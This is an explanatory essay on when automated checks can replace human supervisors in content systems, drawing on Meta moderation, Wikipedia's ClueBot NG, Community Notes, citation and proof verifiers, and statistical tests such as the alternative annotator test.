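# Taking humans out of content systems: when automated checks can replace human supervision, and what is lost

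## What human checkers do in a content system

A content system is an organised process for selecting, writing, checking, publishing and removing material, and for hearing appeals against the result. Encyclopedias, news sites and social platforms all run one. People used to do nearly all the checking, but software now does a growing share. Could automated checks replace the people who supervise content, and what would be lost if they did?

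Automation is attractive partly because checking content is unpleasant work. *Platforms on the hook* (Vargas Penagos, 2025), a legal study of human involvement in moderation, cites John Milton, who warned in 17th-century England that a censor of books would have to be learned and judicious and would find the work "tedious and unpleasing". Social platforms have the same problem, but with more posts than any staff could read and worse material. As the digital-rights group EFF points out, moderators look at violent, sexual and degrading posts for a living, often for little pay and with serious harm to their mental health.

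Wikipedia, Meta and X's Community Notes divide the work between people and machines differently. Volunteers write and edit Wikipedia, which had over 61 million articles in some 320 languages by 2023. Bots make as many as 16.5 percent of the edits to its English edition, according to *Machines in the Margins* (Reeves and Simperl, 2025). Most of these bots correct mistakes, link pages or do administrative chores, and one, ClueBot NG, undoes vandalism on its own.

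Meta owns Facebook and Instagram and has more than three billion users. Paid reviewers and automated systems enforce its rules together, but AI is doing a growing share of the work. Meta (2026) announced a move to more advanced AI enforcement over the next few years. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, reported that AI was already doing half of the content review by June 2026.

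Community Notes attaches corrections and context to posts on the social network X. Users write the notes and other users rate them, and a note appears only when enough raters with differing perspectives agree that it is fair and accurate. AI programs are now allowed to write notes too, but human raters still decide which ones appear (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026, *Community-driven API and AI writer design for openly scaling Community Notes*).

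### One post through the stages

In May 2023 a Pakistani politician gave a speech in parliament that called for the "sacrifice" and "hanging" of public officials, himself included. A small Urdu-language news outlet posted a video of it on Facebook the next day, and users shared the post about 20,000 times. The post eventually reached the Oversight Board, a body that Meta funds to review its moderation decisions. The Board's *Reporting on Pakistani Parliament Speech* (2024) describes most of the post's path through the system, which is unusually detailed documentation for a single post.

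The outlet, not Meta, picked this speech from the day's news, which takes some sense of what readers need to know in a political crisis with elections due. It added only a caption and some text over the video. The caption repeated the line about hanging and mentioned the strong reaction in parliament but did not endorse the speech, so the post fell under an exception in Meta's rules for content that raises awareness of a threat. The caption's writer had contributed a stance towards the speech as well as a description of it.

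The content was published before any of the checks the Board describes, as is normal on a social platform. At a newspaper, an editor would usually read the text first. The editor can hold a story until someone resolves a doubt about it, and people can ask the editor afterwards why it ran.

Over about three months beginning in June, Meta's automated systems flagged a post that called for hangings as a possible violation 45 times. Human reviewers looked at two of those reports. They had to judge whether the call was a threat or a figure of speech. One found no violation, and the other found that the post broke the rule against violence and incitement.

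Meta would presumably have removed the post after the second verdict if the outlet had not belonged to cross-check, a Meta programme that gives certain accounts an extra level of review. The post stayed up while awaiting this review, and Meta's policy and subject specialists then cleared it. At this stage a person can decide not to enforce a rule that seems to apply, because the public has an interest in the material.

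In the last stage, Meta itself referred the case to the Board, so this was not an ordinary appeal. The Board consulted experts on Pakistan's language and politics, who explained that Pakistani politicians commonly use violent language for emphasis, that the talk of sacrifice alluded to a myth about the flooding of the Nile, and that the speaker had a reputation as a moderate. The Board agreed that the post should stay. An appeal can also change the rules. In May 2023 the awareness-raising exception existed only in Meta's internal guidance to reviewers. Meta later made it public, as the Board had recommended in an earlier case.

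This case shows the limits of human review. Forty-five flags led to two readings, the readers disagreed, and the post got the extra review that decided the outcome because of who had shared it. A human check also does not guarantee an explanation. In another case, Meta told the Oversight Board that it could not explain why two reviewers had wrongly removed a post, and that moderators do not have to document their reasons beyond classifying the content.

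Catching errors is only part of a human checker's job. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes a range of roles. In Vargas Penagos's summary, a person may also stop the system in an emergency, give reasons that make a decision legitimate, protect the dignity of the people it affects, take responsibility for it, slow the process down, or act as an intermediary between the system and its users. A machine that made fewer mistakes than the reviewers would take over error correction but not these other roles.

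How much that matters is disputed. Griffin and Stallman (2024), whom Vargas Penagos discusses, argue that under the EU's platform law the roles that count are improving the system and giving users decisions they can understand. They doubt that moderators in poor working conditions do much for anyone's dignity, and they see no need to keep a person just for accountability when the law already sets rules on liability. On their view, automated checks have considerably fewer human roles to replace.

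### In, on and out of the loop

The common terms for dividing decisions between people and machines are familiar from the debate over autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) distinguishes robots that fire only on a human command, robots that a human operator can override, and robots that need no human input. The same distinctions apply to content systems.

In a human-in-the-loop system, a person must approve each decision before it takes effect. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes a program that drafts Community Notes about US elections. DiResta approves each draft before it goes to the raters.

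With a human on the loop, the machine acts alone while a person watches and can step in. During its 2010 trial, ClueBot NG reverted edits by itself, but administrators had a shut-off, which one user used for about a day, according to Wikipedia's *Bots/Requests for approval/ClueBot NG/Trial 2* (2010).

Without a human in the loop, the system acts on its own, and a person reviews the decision only after a complaint, or never. For example, Digital Rights Monitor recounts that in October 2020 automated moderation removed a Brazilian user's Instagram photo about breast cancer awareness under the adult nudity rule.

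The line between a human "on the loop" and one "out of the loop" is less clear than the definitions suggest. Human Rights Watch counts a weapon as fully autonomous even with a person on the loop, if the supervision is limited enough. Supervision is often limited, according to Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"*, because people who watch a largely autonomous system get bored and stop paying attention, and because many systems work too fast for anyone to challenge them in time. A reviewer in the loop who approves whatever the machine proposes also has control in name only. Enarsson and colleagues, in work Vargas Penagos draws on, call this quasi-automation.

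These terms fit single stages better than whole systems, because a system can be automated at one stage and human at the next. In the Pakistani case, software flagged content and people judged it. On Community Notes, a program may write a note, but only human raters can get it shown to readers. The order can also be reversed, as when a user reports a post and a machine evaluates the report. Under the plans in Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), AI takes on more routine enforcement, while people still write the rules and make the final decision when someone appeals a disabled account.

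Automating one stage changes the work at the others. According to Vargas Penagos, Jhaver, Birman and colleagues (2019) studied Reddit, a discussion site where volunteers moderate with the help of a simple rule-based tool. The tool could make moderation more efficient, but volunteers also had to correct its mistakes and answer the complaints that followed. Human decisions also affect the automated checks. When a Meta reviewer labels a post as a violation, the label goes into the data that Meta uses to train its models.

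### Four measures of error

Whether a program can take over a stage depends partly on how often it makes mistakes and which kind it makes. A single accuracy figure is a poor guide, because if 4 percent of comments on a site break the rules, a program that never flags anything is right 96 percent of the time.

Take an invented site with 1,000 comments and a program that does flag some of them:

| | Breaks the rules | Acceptable | Total |
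|---|---|---|---|
| Program flags it | 36 | 24 | 60 |
| Program lets it through | 4 | 936 | 940 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all items that are violations, here 40 out of 1,000, or 4 percent. Recall is the share of violations that the program catches, 36 out of 40, or 90 percent. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable items that it flags, 24 out of 960, or 2.5 percent. Precision is the share of flagged items that really are violations, 36 out of 60, or 60 percent.

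The program wrongly flags only one in 40 acceptable comments, but two of every five flags are mistakes. This is because acceptable comments are so numerous that even a small fraction of them makes up a large share of what it flags.

The share of flags that are correct falls as violations become rarer. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook, a measure similar to the base rate, at 0.20 to 0.21 percent in the second quarter of 2026. Suppose the same invented program, with recall and false positive rate unchanged, checks 10,000 items of which 0.2 percent are violations. It catches 18 of the 20 violations and wrongly flags about 250 acceptable items. Only about one flag in fifteen is correct, so a program that looked tolerable on the first site would be useless on this one unless a person read every flag.

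Meta does far better than that, but its figures show the same gap between the two ways of counting. *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) estimated that Meta had wrongly removed less than 0.1 percent of everything people posted on Facebook and Instagram, and that about one removal in ten was a mistake. In the first half of 2026, precision averaged around 91 percent on Facebook and 92 percent on Instagram.

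These numbers cannot show whether machines or people check better, because they combine the mistakes of both. They also depend on human judgement. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that people label a sample of the items Meta has acted on, and a third person may break the tie when two disagree. The result is used as the reference label, which is the answer counted as correct in the test.

Checkers also can't tell from a sample of removed posts how many violations stayed up. To estimate recall, they have to look for violations the system missed. NewsGuard, a company that rates the credibility of news sites, did this for Community Notes before the US midterm elections of November 2026. It collected posts on X that made false claims about the elections and found no note on 93.1 percent of them, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study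 says*. Recall was therefore about 7 percent on the posts NewsGuard chose, but it may be different for false posts on X in general.

### Two claims about replacing people

One claim is that more training data will make human supervision unnecessary. This ambition dates back at least to the first ClueBot, whose programmer, Amethyst (2026), recounts asking, "Why can't a computer fix vandalism all by itself?" During the 2010 trial of its successor, a developer replied to complaints about good edits the bot had reverted for no visible reason, writing that such errors "should virtually disappear as the dataset grows".

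That prediction concerned one kind of error in one bot. It would justify removing supervisors only if the remaining errors came from a shortage of examples and the supervisors did nothing except catch errors. In July 2026, EFF acknowledged that training might make moderation models more precise over time but considered the question unsettled.

The other claim is that bots can improve content but cannot originate it. Originating content means adding information or judgement that was not already in the recorded material, rather than correcting, arranging or summarising what was there. Wikipedia offers only weak support for this claim. Bots that generate content are the smallest group in Reeves and Simperl's account, but Wikipedia's policy at the time strongly discouraged editors from writing articles with language models, so such bots may be rare more because of what the community permits than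 because of what the software can do.

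## Which checks a machine can settle

Whether a machine can take over a check depends largely on what makes the answer right. Suppose an encyclopedia article about a town has this invented sentence: "Unemployment fell to 4.1 percent in 2024 because of the new port, a remarkable recovery." A footnote links to a report by the statistics office. An editor could ask five different kinds of question about it:

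| Kind of check | Question | What makes the answer right |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical fact | Does the link open? | The result of trying it |
| Agreement with a record | Is 4.1 percent the official figure? | The entry in the dataset |
| Support by a source | Does the report credit the port? | The meaning of the report |
| Fit with a written rule | Is "remarkable" neutral wording? | The site's rule and how the site reads it |
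| Contested judgement | Does this deserve a place in the article? | Nothing that all editors accept |

A verifier is a program or model that judges whether content is accurate or follows a rule. It needs to interpret very little to answer the first question and a great deal to answer the last.

### Mechanical facts and proofs

A program can check a link by requesting the address and looking at the reply. It can check many academic references the same way, because they carry a DOI, a permanent identifier that leads to the paper. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) measured how well this catches fabricated references, which language models often produce and which have appeared in published papers. On a set of 1,119 references, a program that tested only the DOI caught 21.8 percent of the bad ones and wrongly flagged 4.3 percent of the good ones.

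The test is easy to run but limited, because over half of the genuine references had no DOI, and a made-up reference can carry a real DOI that belongs to another paper. Lookups can also fail. In one trial, 53.7 percent of references had an unfinished lookup, and better access settings and slower requests cut that share to 10.0 percent.

Mathematical proof is the clearest case of full automation, because a machine can check the whole argument. In Lean, a programming language and proof checker, a person or an AI system writes a formal statement and then a proof of it. A small core program rejects the proof unless every step follows by fixed rules from axioms, definitions and earlier results. Nobody has to read the proof to trust it, which is useful now that AI systems produce so much new mathematics.

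Lean can't check whether the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant. The Goldbach conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone forgets "greater than 2" when translating it, the statement becomes false, because 2 is not the sum of two primes. Lean would then accept a short, valid disproof that has no bearing on Goldbach's conjecture. A translation can also reverse an implication or weaken the conclusion, as *FaithSieve* (2026) points out.

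*Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a library of open problems written in Lean, calls such an error a misformalization. The translator may have mistranslated a clear text, or the text may have left out details or failed to state what its author intended. A Lean expert who doesn't know the field will find the last kind the hardest to fix. The mathematician Paul Erdős sometimes posed problems ambiguously, and Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that Thomas Bloom, who keeps an online list of Erdős's problems, had to work out the most sensible version.

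An AI system's review of its own statements may not catch these errors. *AI4SLT* (2026), a project that formalized part of the theory of machine learning, found three wrong statements that had survived several rounds of such review. The AI agent kept failing to finish the proofs and proposed ever larger rewrites, until a person constructed counterexamples. A false statement can't be proved, so repeated failures are a warning, but the proof of a true statement that isn't the intended one can succeed with no sign of the error.

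Epoch AI, a research group that tests models on Erdős's problems, therefore uses a program called Comparator to accept or reject each proof, but Bloom reviewed every statement that Epoch's software had translated. Models may eventually do some of this reviewing too, and *LeanReviewBench* (2026) tests how well they can tell faithful statements from misaligned ones. Even if a person has to review the statements, reading one is usually far less work than reading its proof.

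### Agreement with a record

Many claims on a news site or in an encyclopedia can be checked against a record, though few can be proved. The verifier picks out a name, number or title, looks for the corresponding entry, and reports a match, a mismatch or no entry.

A majority vote among language models can wrongly reject genuine references. Kim and colleagues tested a three-model vote on 132 references. Of these, 80 were fabricated and 52 were genuine papers that their benchmark had labelled fake until an audit corrected the labels. The vote identified 78 of the fabrications but also called 35 of the genuine papers fake.

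Those 52 papers were unusually hard cases, and the researchers counted "uncertain" as "fake". The models do better on ordinary references. Claude Opus 4.7, one of the better models, wrongly flagged about 15 percent of the genuine references in the main test. Still, the three models would have repeated the mistake that the audit corrected.

Voting removes errors that the voters make independently, but these models tend to make the same error of misclassifying unfamiliar papers as fake. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41.1 percent of genuine references in the main test and 75.9 percent of those from 2024 and 2025, which were mostly too recent for it to know. Asking another model with similar gaps adds little, but a database can show that the paper exists.

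A rule-based program that looked references up in databases also did better than a majority vote of twelve models. The program caught 82.0 percent of bad references and wrongly flagged 5.1 percent of good ones, while the models caught 77.9 percent and wrongly flagged 19.1 percent. However, the same researchers built the program and the benchmark, and they included a genuine reference only if they could confirm it in databases, so the program's advantage may be smaller on references from real submissions.

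A verifier with access to databases can still use them badly. When Kim and colleagues allowed GPT-5.1 up to five database lookups per reference, it flagged 96.7 percent of the bad references but also 47.8 percent of the good ones. It tended to flag a paper as soon as one database had no entry for it, although each database covers only part of the literature. In another trial, the researchers included the lookup program's findings in GPT-5.1's instructions, but the model often overrode those findings. It caught 47.8 percent of references with swapped authors, while the program alone caught 98.5 percent.

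A database match is much stronger evidence that a reference is real than a missing entry is that it is fabricated. Kim and colleagues recommend flagging a reference only if every database lacks it or an entry contradicts it, and sending the other doubtful cases to a person. Databases also lag behind new work. Fifteen of eighteen verifiers flagged all 35 genuine preprints in a set from February 2026. Fabrications are also rare. If 2 percent of references are fabricated, only one in every six to ten flags from even the best independent verifiers catches a fabrication. Kim and colleagues advise against automatically rejecting papers because of these flags.

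Record checks can also be too literal. Gupta (2026), in *VERITYGATE*, tested explanations of credit card recommendations. An optimisation program picked the best cards for a household, and a language model explained the choice and listed the evidence, names and numbers behind each claim. Each claim then had to pass four gates:

- The cited evidence exists in the program's output.
- Every name is on an approved list.
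- Every number matches a recorded one character for character.
- The evidence is of the right type, so a claim that a card is worth its fee must cite a break-even calculation.

Gupta ran 900 explanations by three models through the gates, half written with the full evidence and half with only a summary. Even with the full evidence, only 19.7 percent of GPT-4o-mini's claims and 52.1 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's passed. One chance to repair the errors raised those shares to 28.0 and 54.3 percent.

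A rejected claim was not necessarily false. All of Sonnet's remaining failures broke the rule about types of evidence, and only one also had a number that didn't match. Three people compared 25 claims with the evidence, in a sample that excluded failures of the type rule, and their majority agreed with the verifier only half the time. The verifier had rejected four claims that all three people accepted, mainly because it treated 2400.0 and 2400.00 as different numbers.

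That is easy to fix. A harder problem is that the gates check only the list of names and numbers, so a model can put something unsupported in the prose, leave it off the list, and still pass.

### When the record is wrong

The Los Angeles Times program Quakebot writes short news stories from US Geological Survey (USGS) earthquake alerts by copying details such as the place and magnitude into a template. When Slate (2014) described the program, a human editor still reviewed its drafts before publication. For one earthquake that March, the editor glanced over the text and had it online in about three minutes.

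By June 2017 the newspaper was publishing such stories automatically. On June 21, researchers were correcting the recorded location of a magnitude 6.8 earthquake that hit Santa Barbara in 1925. USGS's *Errata for Latest Earthquakes* explains that the agency's software misread the year as 2025 and sent out an alert. Within minutes the newspaper had published a story and a tweet about an earthquake nobody had felt, according to the Anchorage Daily News article *A massive earthquake was reported in California on Wednesday — by mistake* (2017). It retracted the story 20 minutes later.

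Quakebot's story matched the alert, so a verifier that compared the two would have passed it even though the alert was wrong. Other checks might have stopped the story. The alert's subject line had a date eight years in the future, which a simple mechanical test would catch. According to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Twitter, newsrooms quiver over false alarm about massive Calif. quake*, the earthquake also never appeared on the USGS website, so a second lookup would have found nothing. An editor might also have noticed the date, but perhaps not from a glance like the one the 2014 story got.

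A second record helps only if it is unlikely to share the first one's faults. In December 2025, the USGS early-warning system issued an alert for a magnitude 5.9 earthquake in Nevada that never happened. The system had data from five seismometers, but USGS (2026) found that three of them had given false readings because of malfunctioning communications. The three language models that mistook genuine papers for fakes had a similar weakness. But stricter quality standards, in USGS's experience, also hold back reports of real earthquakes.

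### Whether a source supports a claim

A footnote can link to the right report even if the report doesn't support the sentence. To test this, a verifier usually splits the text into single claims, searches the source for relevant passages, and uses a model to check whether those passages support each claim.

*Peerify* (Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to peer reviewers' claims about scientific papers. The verifier labels each claim as supported, partially supported, not supported or impossible to determine from the paper. *Peerify* tested five models on 800 claims from reviews for two machine learning conferences, and two people labelled 300 of those claims by hand. It also included an easier test that used 500 claims taken directly from papers.

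On the easier test, o4-mini was right 87 percent of the time when it had the whole paper and up to 90 percent when it had only retrieved passages. With the whole paper, no model got more than 38 percent of the 300 hand-labelled claims right.

All 500 of the easy claims were supported, so a program that always answered "supported" would have scored 100 percent. On the 300 hand-labelled claims, always answering "partially supported" would have scored 36 percent, nearly as much as the best model. The low scores on these claims may partly reflect missing evidence, because the researchers labelled them using the authors' replies to reviewers, which the verifier did not see. When they labelled the full set of 800 claims from the papers alone, they found 359 impossible to determine. The five models were also small or fairly old, and stronger ones may do better.

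The researchers examined 150 errors on the easy claims. In 83 of them, the verifier had the right passage but did not mark the claim as supported because the passage left out some small detail of the claim. In another 54, the search had not found the right passage.

Finding the right passage can matter more than the final judgement. In *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts*, Deka and Singh (2026) tested models on health claims and scored them from 0 to 1, combining precision and recall and weighting each possible verdict equally. Language models asked only for a verdict scored 0.33 without evidence, 0.34 with abstracts retrieved from a medical database, and 0.65 with the correct evidence. With retrieved abstracts, the scores of smaller specialised models fell from 0.55 to 0.39. An abstract on the right topic may not address the claim, and it can mislead a verifier designed for evidence that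 does.

Even with the right source, a verifier needs a standard for how closely a claim must follow it. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello, 2025) checked 11,943 claims for which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had cited YouTube videos. Three models judged each claim against the video's transcript, title and description. The share of claims judged unsupported ranged from 3.7 to 18.7 percent, depending on the judge. Much of this gap arose because the strictest judge more readily rejected claims that overstated the source. One human annotator accepted 12 claims that this judge had flagged. A publisher could change the measured error rate several-fold by choosing a different judge.

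### Written rules and contested judgement

To check content against a written rule, a verifier has to identify the rule's conditions, look for them in the item, and apply any exceptions. Some rules, such as VerityGate's rule about types of evidence, need only a lookup. In a separate sample of 25 claims, the majority of three people agreed with the strict reading of that rule 88 percent of the time. Other rules, such as those against hate speech, depend on context and intent, so a model has to estimate how the site's reviewers would apply them.

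Even a rule about references can be unclear. Kim and colleagues found that machine learning conferences disagree about what counts as a hallucinated citation. ICML's 2026 instructions cover only works that do not seem to exist and exclude real papers cited with the wrong venue. ICLR's definition includes references with egregiously wrong details. ACL lists hallucinated references as grounds for rejection without defining them. When Kim and colleagues rescored 20 verifier set-ups so that flagging a real but badly cited work counted as a mistake, 16 changed rank and a different one came first. A conference therefore needs to decide which errors it wants to catch before it can sensibly choose a verifier.

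A clearer rule doesn't help when people disagree about the judgment itself, such as whether a paper is important or whether an event deserves a paragraph in an encyclopedia. Neither question has an answer that a verifier could look up. A developer can collect people's ratings and train or instruct a model to predict them. The predictions may be useful, but they don't show that people who disagree with them are wrong.

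A model's preference is no substitute either. Gupta asked GPT-4o, now an old model, which of two explanations was more useful, then asked again with the order reversed. It chose whichever came first 83 percent of the time and switched to the other explanation in 66 percent of the pairs.

The line between factual claims and opinions is hard to draw, which makes it difficult to give the first to a machine and the second to people. In Peerify, a model classified 444 of the 800 claims as objective and 356 as subjective. Two other models then judged whether the claims had support, and a person stepped in whenever they disagreed. The two models disagreed on 41.4 percent of the objective claims and 38.2 percent of the subjective ones.

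## Testing a machine against the human it would replace

Even when machines can in principle settle a check, a particular program may do it badly, and so may the reviewers it would replace. A site can find out only by testing both on the same items. A fair test has three arms: reviewers alone, the program alone, and reviewers with the program's help. The site needs the first arm to tell whether a program that is right 88 percent of the time would be an improvement. It also needs the second, because a program that helps reviewers might do better without them.

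### Setting up the comparison

The test items should be a random sample of those the program would handle in use. Test collections often contain far more errors than real traffic, which can reverse a result. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, studied questions that rest on a false premise. They found that about 13 of 100 real questions to a chatbot had one, while some benchmarks contain only such questions. When they weighted their results by the realistic share, one of the best methods for catching false premises ranked last overall, and simply answering the question ranked first.

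This happened because the models also rejected true premises. With web search, Google's Gemini 3 Flash rejected 96 of 100 false premises about cancer but accepted only 36 of 116 true ones. At those rates, it would be right about 64 percent of the time if half the premises were false, and about 39 percent if 13 percent were false.

Complaints are no substitute for a random sample, because some errors go unreported. During ClueBot NG's 2010 trial on Wikipedia, a new editor whose good edit the bot had undone found the reporting procedure so daunting that they "basically blew it off".

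Someone also has to establish the right answer for each item. These reference labels should come from people who are not reviewers in the test and can't see what the reviewers or the program answered. Another model is a poor substitute, because AI judges can differ widely, as they did over Gemini's YouTube citations. In *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (Ortu, Yook and colleagues, 2026), three AI judges rated 8, 17 and 28 percent of GPT-4.1 mini's answers about contested historical events as not factual. The judges agreed on which of five models was best and which was worst, so one judge might be enough for a rough ranking, but not for an error rate.

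In *Auto-Features*, Ventirozos, Nteka and colleagues (2026) compared a Gemini model with people before letting it match phrases in car adverts to a catalogue of features on its own. They measured agreement with kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.641 between pairs of people and 0.682 between the model and a person.

The first figure comes from 108 tasks and the second from 1,301, so Ventirozos and colleagues claim only that the model is as reliable as one more annotator (a person who labels items). Even that claim may be too strong, because the people weren't working independently of the machine. Earlier Gemini models had marked the first draft of the phrases and helped to rank the options that people chose from.

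The human side of the test should resemble the site's real review process. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had crowd workers check 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to users. Single workers were right 75.1 percent of the time, and the majority vote of several was right 80.6 percent of the time. A site that gives each post to one reviewer should therefore test single reviewers. A site with trained fact-checkers shouldn't use either figure, because both come from crowd workers.

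The assisted arm needs a definition too. A site should test the screen its reviewers will actually use, because "with the program's help" can mean many things. *ComplLLM* (2026) describes a preregistered experiment in which people judged whether chatbot replies were toxic. Depending on the condition, they saw no hint, only the AI's verdict, or a short explanation of a relevant pattern in the reply with an excerpt.

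For each arm and each rule, the site should count missed violations and false alarms separately, because the two errors do different kinds of harm. It should also report results for each language, because a low overall error rate can hide a high rate in one language. Suppose 95 percent of a sample is in English, where the program errs on 2 percent of posts, and 5 percent is in Urdu, where it errs on 20 percent. Its overall error rate is only 2.9 percent.

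### The alternative annotator test

For some rules a site has no reference labels, because the right answer is whatever competent reviewers would decide. A common shortcut is to count how often the model agrees with the majority of reviewers. But single reviewers also disagree with the majority, so a score of 80 percent could be good or bad. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, compare the model with each person instead:

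1. At least three people label the same items, and so does the model. Usually 50 to 100 items are enough.
2. The tester sets one person aside and checks, item by item, how well that person's label and the model's label each match the labels of the others.
3. The tester works out the share of items on which the model matches the others at least as well as the person does, and the share on which the person matches them at least as well as the model. A tie counts towards both shares.
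4. Because a model is cheaper, the tester subtracts an allowance, ε, from the person's share. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. If m is the model's share and h is the person's, the model wins when the data show that m > h − ε by more than chance would explain.
5. The tester repeats this for every person. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

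In an invented example, three trained reviewers and a model label the same 100 comments as acceptable or unacceptable. All four labels match on 70 comments. On 10, the model's label differs from all three reviewers' labels. On 16, one reviewer's label differs from the other three: Ana's nine times, Ben's six times and Chloe's once. On the last four, the model's label matches one reviewer's and differs from the other two.

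With Ana set aside, the model does worse than she does on the 10 comments where it contradicts everyone and better on the nine where she stands alone. They tie on the other 81. The model's share is therefore 90 percent and Ana's is 91. The same count for the others gives:

| Reviewer set aside | Model's share | Reviewer's share | Reviewer's share minus 15 points | Does the model win? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
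| Ana | 90% | 91% | 76% | Yes |
| Ben | 90% | 94% | 79% | Yes |
| Chloe | 90% | 99% | 84% | No |

The model's 90 percent is above the 84 percent it needs against Chloe, but the margin is too small to count as a win. If the model were really 15 points worse than Chloe, it would still score this well about 3.2 percent of the time. The limit here is only about 2.7 percent, because three comparisons give the model three chances to win by luck. The model still wins against two of the three reviewers, so it passes.

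On a live site, different reviewers usually handle different posts, so the same three people rarely label the same items. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the test to this situation. The adapted test takes three human labels for each item, whoever gave them, replaces one at random with the model's label, and measures how much agreement changes. It repeats this on many resampled sets of items. The model passes if the results clearly show that the swap raises disagreement by no more than 10 percent.

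Omar and colleagues tried 18 models on 20 datasets. Only 95 of 201 model-dataset pairs passed, even with the best of several prompting methods for each model. Every model they tried on restaurant reviews passed, but none passed on a hate speech dataset. Passing on one task is therefore weak evidence that a model will pass on another.

A model can also pass overall but fail with a particular group. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed when the researchers pooled all annotators. When they required a pass in each of 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race, only one passed, and the other three failed among Latinx annotators. A site can likewise require a pass in each language. Calderon and colleagues advise testing each domain separately, with at least three annotators in each, and reporting the number of domains in which the model passes.

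### Why agreement is not truth

In the example, the model loses on all 10 comments where it contradicts the three reviewers, even if it is right about every one. The test also misses mistakes that the model and the reviewers share. Three reviewers who know little about Pakistani politics might all mistake the parliamentary speech about hanging officials for a threat, and a model trained on decisions like theirs might label it the same way. Both versions of the test would count that as agreement.

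The newer test can do well when the correct answers are known. One of the image datasets comes with correct answers, and its human annotators were right about 94 percent of the time. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the annotators, and eight of them passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. But people are much less likely to share a misunderstanding when they name the object in a picture than when they judge a threat.

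The original test also works poorly when violations are rare. On a site where 4 percent of comments break the rules, a program that never flags anything is only about four points behind each competent reviewer. That gap is well within the allowance, so the program passes. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge this flaw and propose giving more weight to items with rare labels.

The result also depends on the choice of people and allowance. A mediocre model can pass if the reviewers are careless. In simulations of the newer test, a model that answered at random sometimes passed when people agreed with one another barely more than chance would predict. A larger allowance also makes passing easier. The models in the original study passed on nearly every dataset when ε was above 0.3 and failed on nearly every one when it was below 0.05. A platform that removes people's posts may need a smaller allowance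 than a researcher who wants cheap labels.

If a site has reference labels, it can compare the model and each reviewer with those labels and set ε to zero. Comparing the model with each reviewer separately also avoids relying on a misleading average. Calderon and colleagues give the example of an exam on which a model scores 70 and three people score 80, 80 and 20. The model beats the human average of 60 but outscores only one of the three people.

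### How many items a claim needs

A hundred items may be enough to show that a model labels much as people do, but not that it almost never makes a mistake. ClueBot NG's trial illustrates this. Some editors wanted the bot to revert no more than 0.1 percent of good edits, instead of the 0.25 percent its operators were then aiming for. One of the operators made the bot more cautious and reported on Wikipedia that it now made no errors on the 963 good edits in the trial set. The operator concluded that the false positive rate "should now be approximately 0.1%".

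Zero errors in 963 edits doesn't establish that. If a bot wrongly reverts a share p of good edits, the chance that it makes no errors on n good edits is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent. For large n, this limit is close to 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. Here it comes to 3/963, or 0.31 percent.

So the trial couldn't rule out the old rate. A bot that wrongly reverts 0.25 percent of good edits would still check 963 good edits without an error about 9 percent of the time. The operator knew the data were limited, and had written half an hour earlier that measuring such low rates requires a very large trial set.

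The table gives the approximate number of acceptable items a test needs before the 95 percent upper limit falls to a given rate:

| False positive rate to show | Items needed if there are no errors | Items needed if there is one error |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 100 | 160 |
| 1% | 300 | 470 |
| 0.25% | 1,200 | 1,900 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,700 |

Showing an error rate of at most 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 good edits without a single error. Showing it separately for each of ten languages takes about 30,000. The edits must also be ones that weren't used to choose the bot's setting. If the operator chose the new setting by looking at the 963 edits, the lack of errors was partly a result of that choice, and the true rate could be higher than calculated.

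Recall can be harder to measure, because the estimate rests only on the violations in the sample, which may be few. A program that catches 18 of the 20 violations in a random sample of 10,000 posts has a measured recall of 90 percent, but its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 68 to 99 percent. The site can narrow this range by sampling more heavily from posts that look suspicious, as long as it also samples the rest and weights the results to match real traffic.

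A machine and the human it would replace need to be judged by the same measure. ClueBot NG's operators reported its false positive rate, while critics on Wikipedia wanted its precision, the usual way to judge a human patroller. One editor estimated that a false positive rate of 0.25 percent meant that one in every 28 reverts was wrong.

Another editor thought their own error rate was probably worse than the bot's, and a critic was sure that skilled patrollers did better. Neither had measurements of how people did on the same edits, which a human comparison group would have provided.

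### Whether a human check adds accuracy

A program and a person together may not make fewer mistakes than either alone, because the person has to notice when the program is wrong. People are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it enough. They can also overrule a machine that was right.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and people with AI. On average, people with AI performed 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g) better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

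The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made things worse than leaving the AI alone (g = −0.54). One research team used the same set-up for several tasks, with an AI that was equally accurate on each. The share of correct answers on two of them was:

| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Human with AI |
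|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

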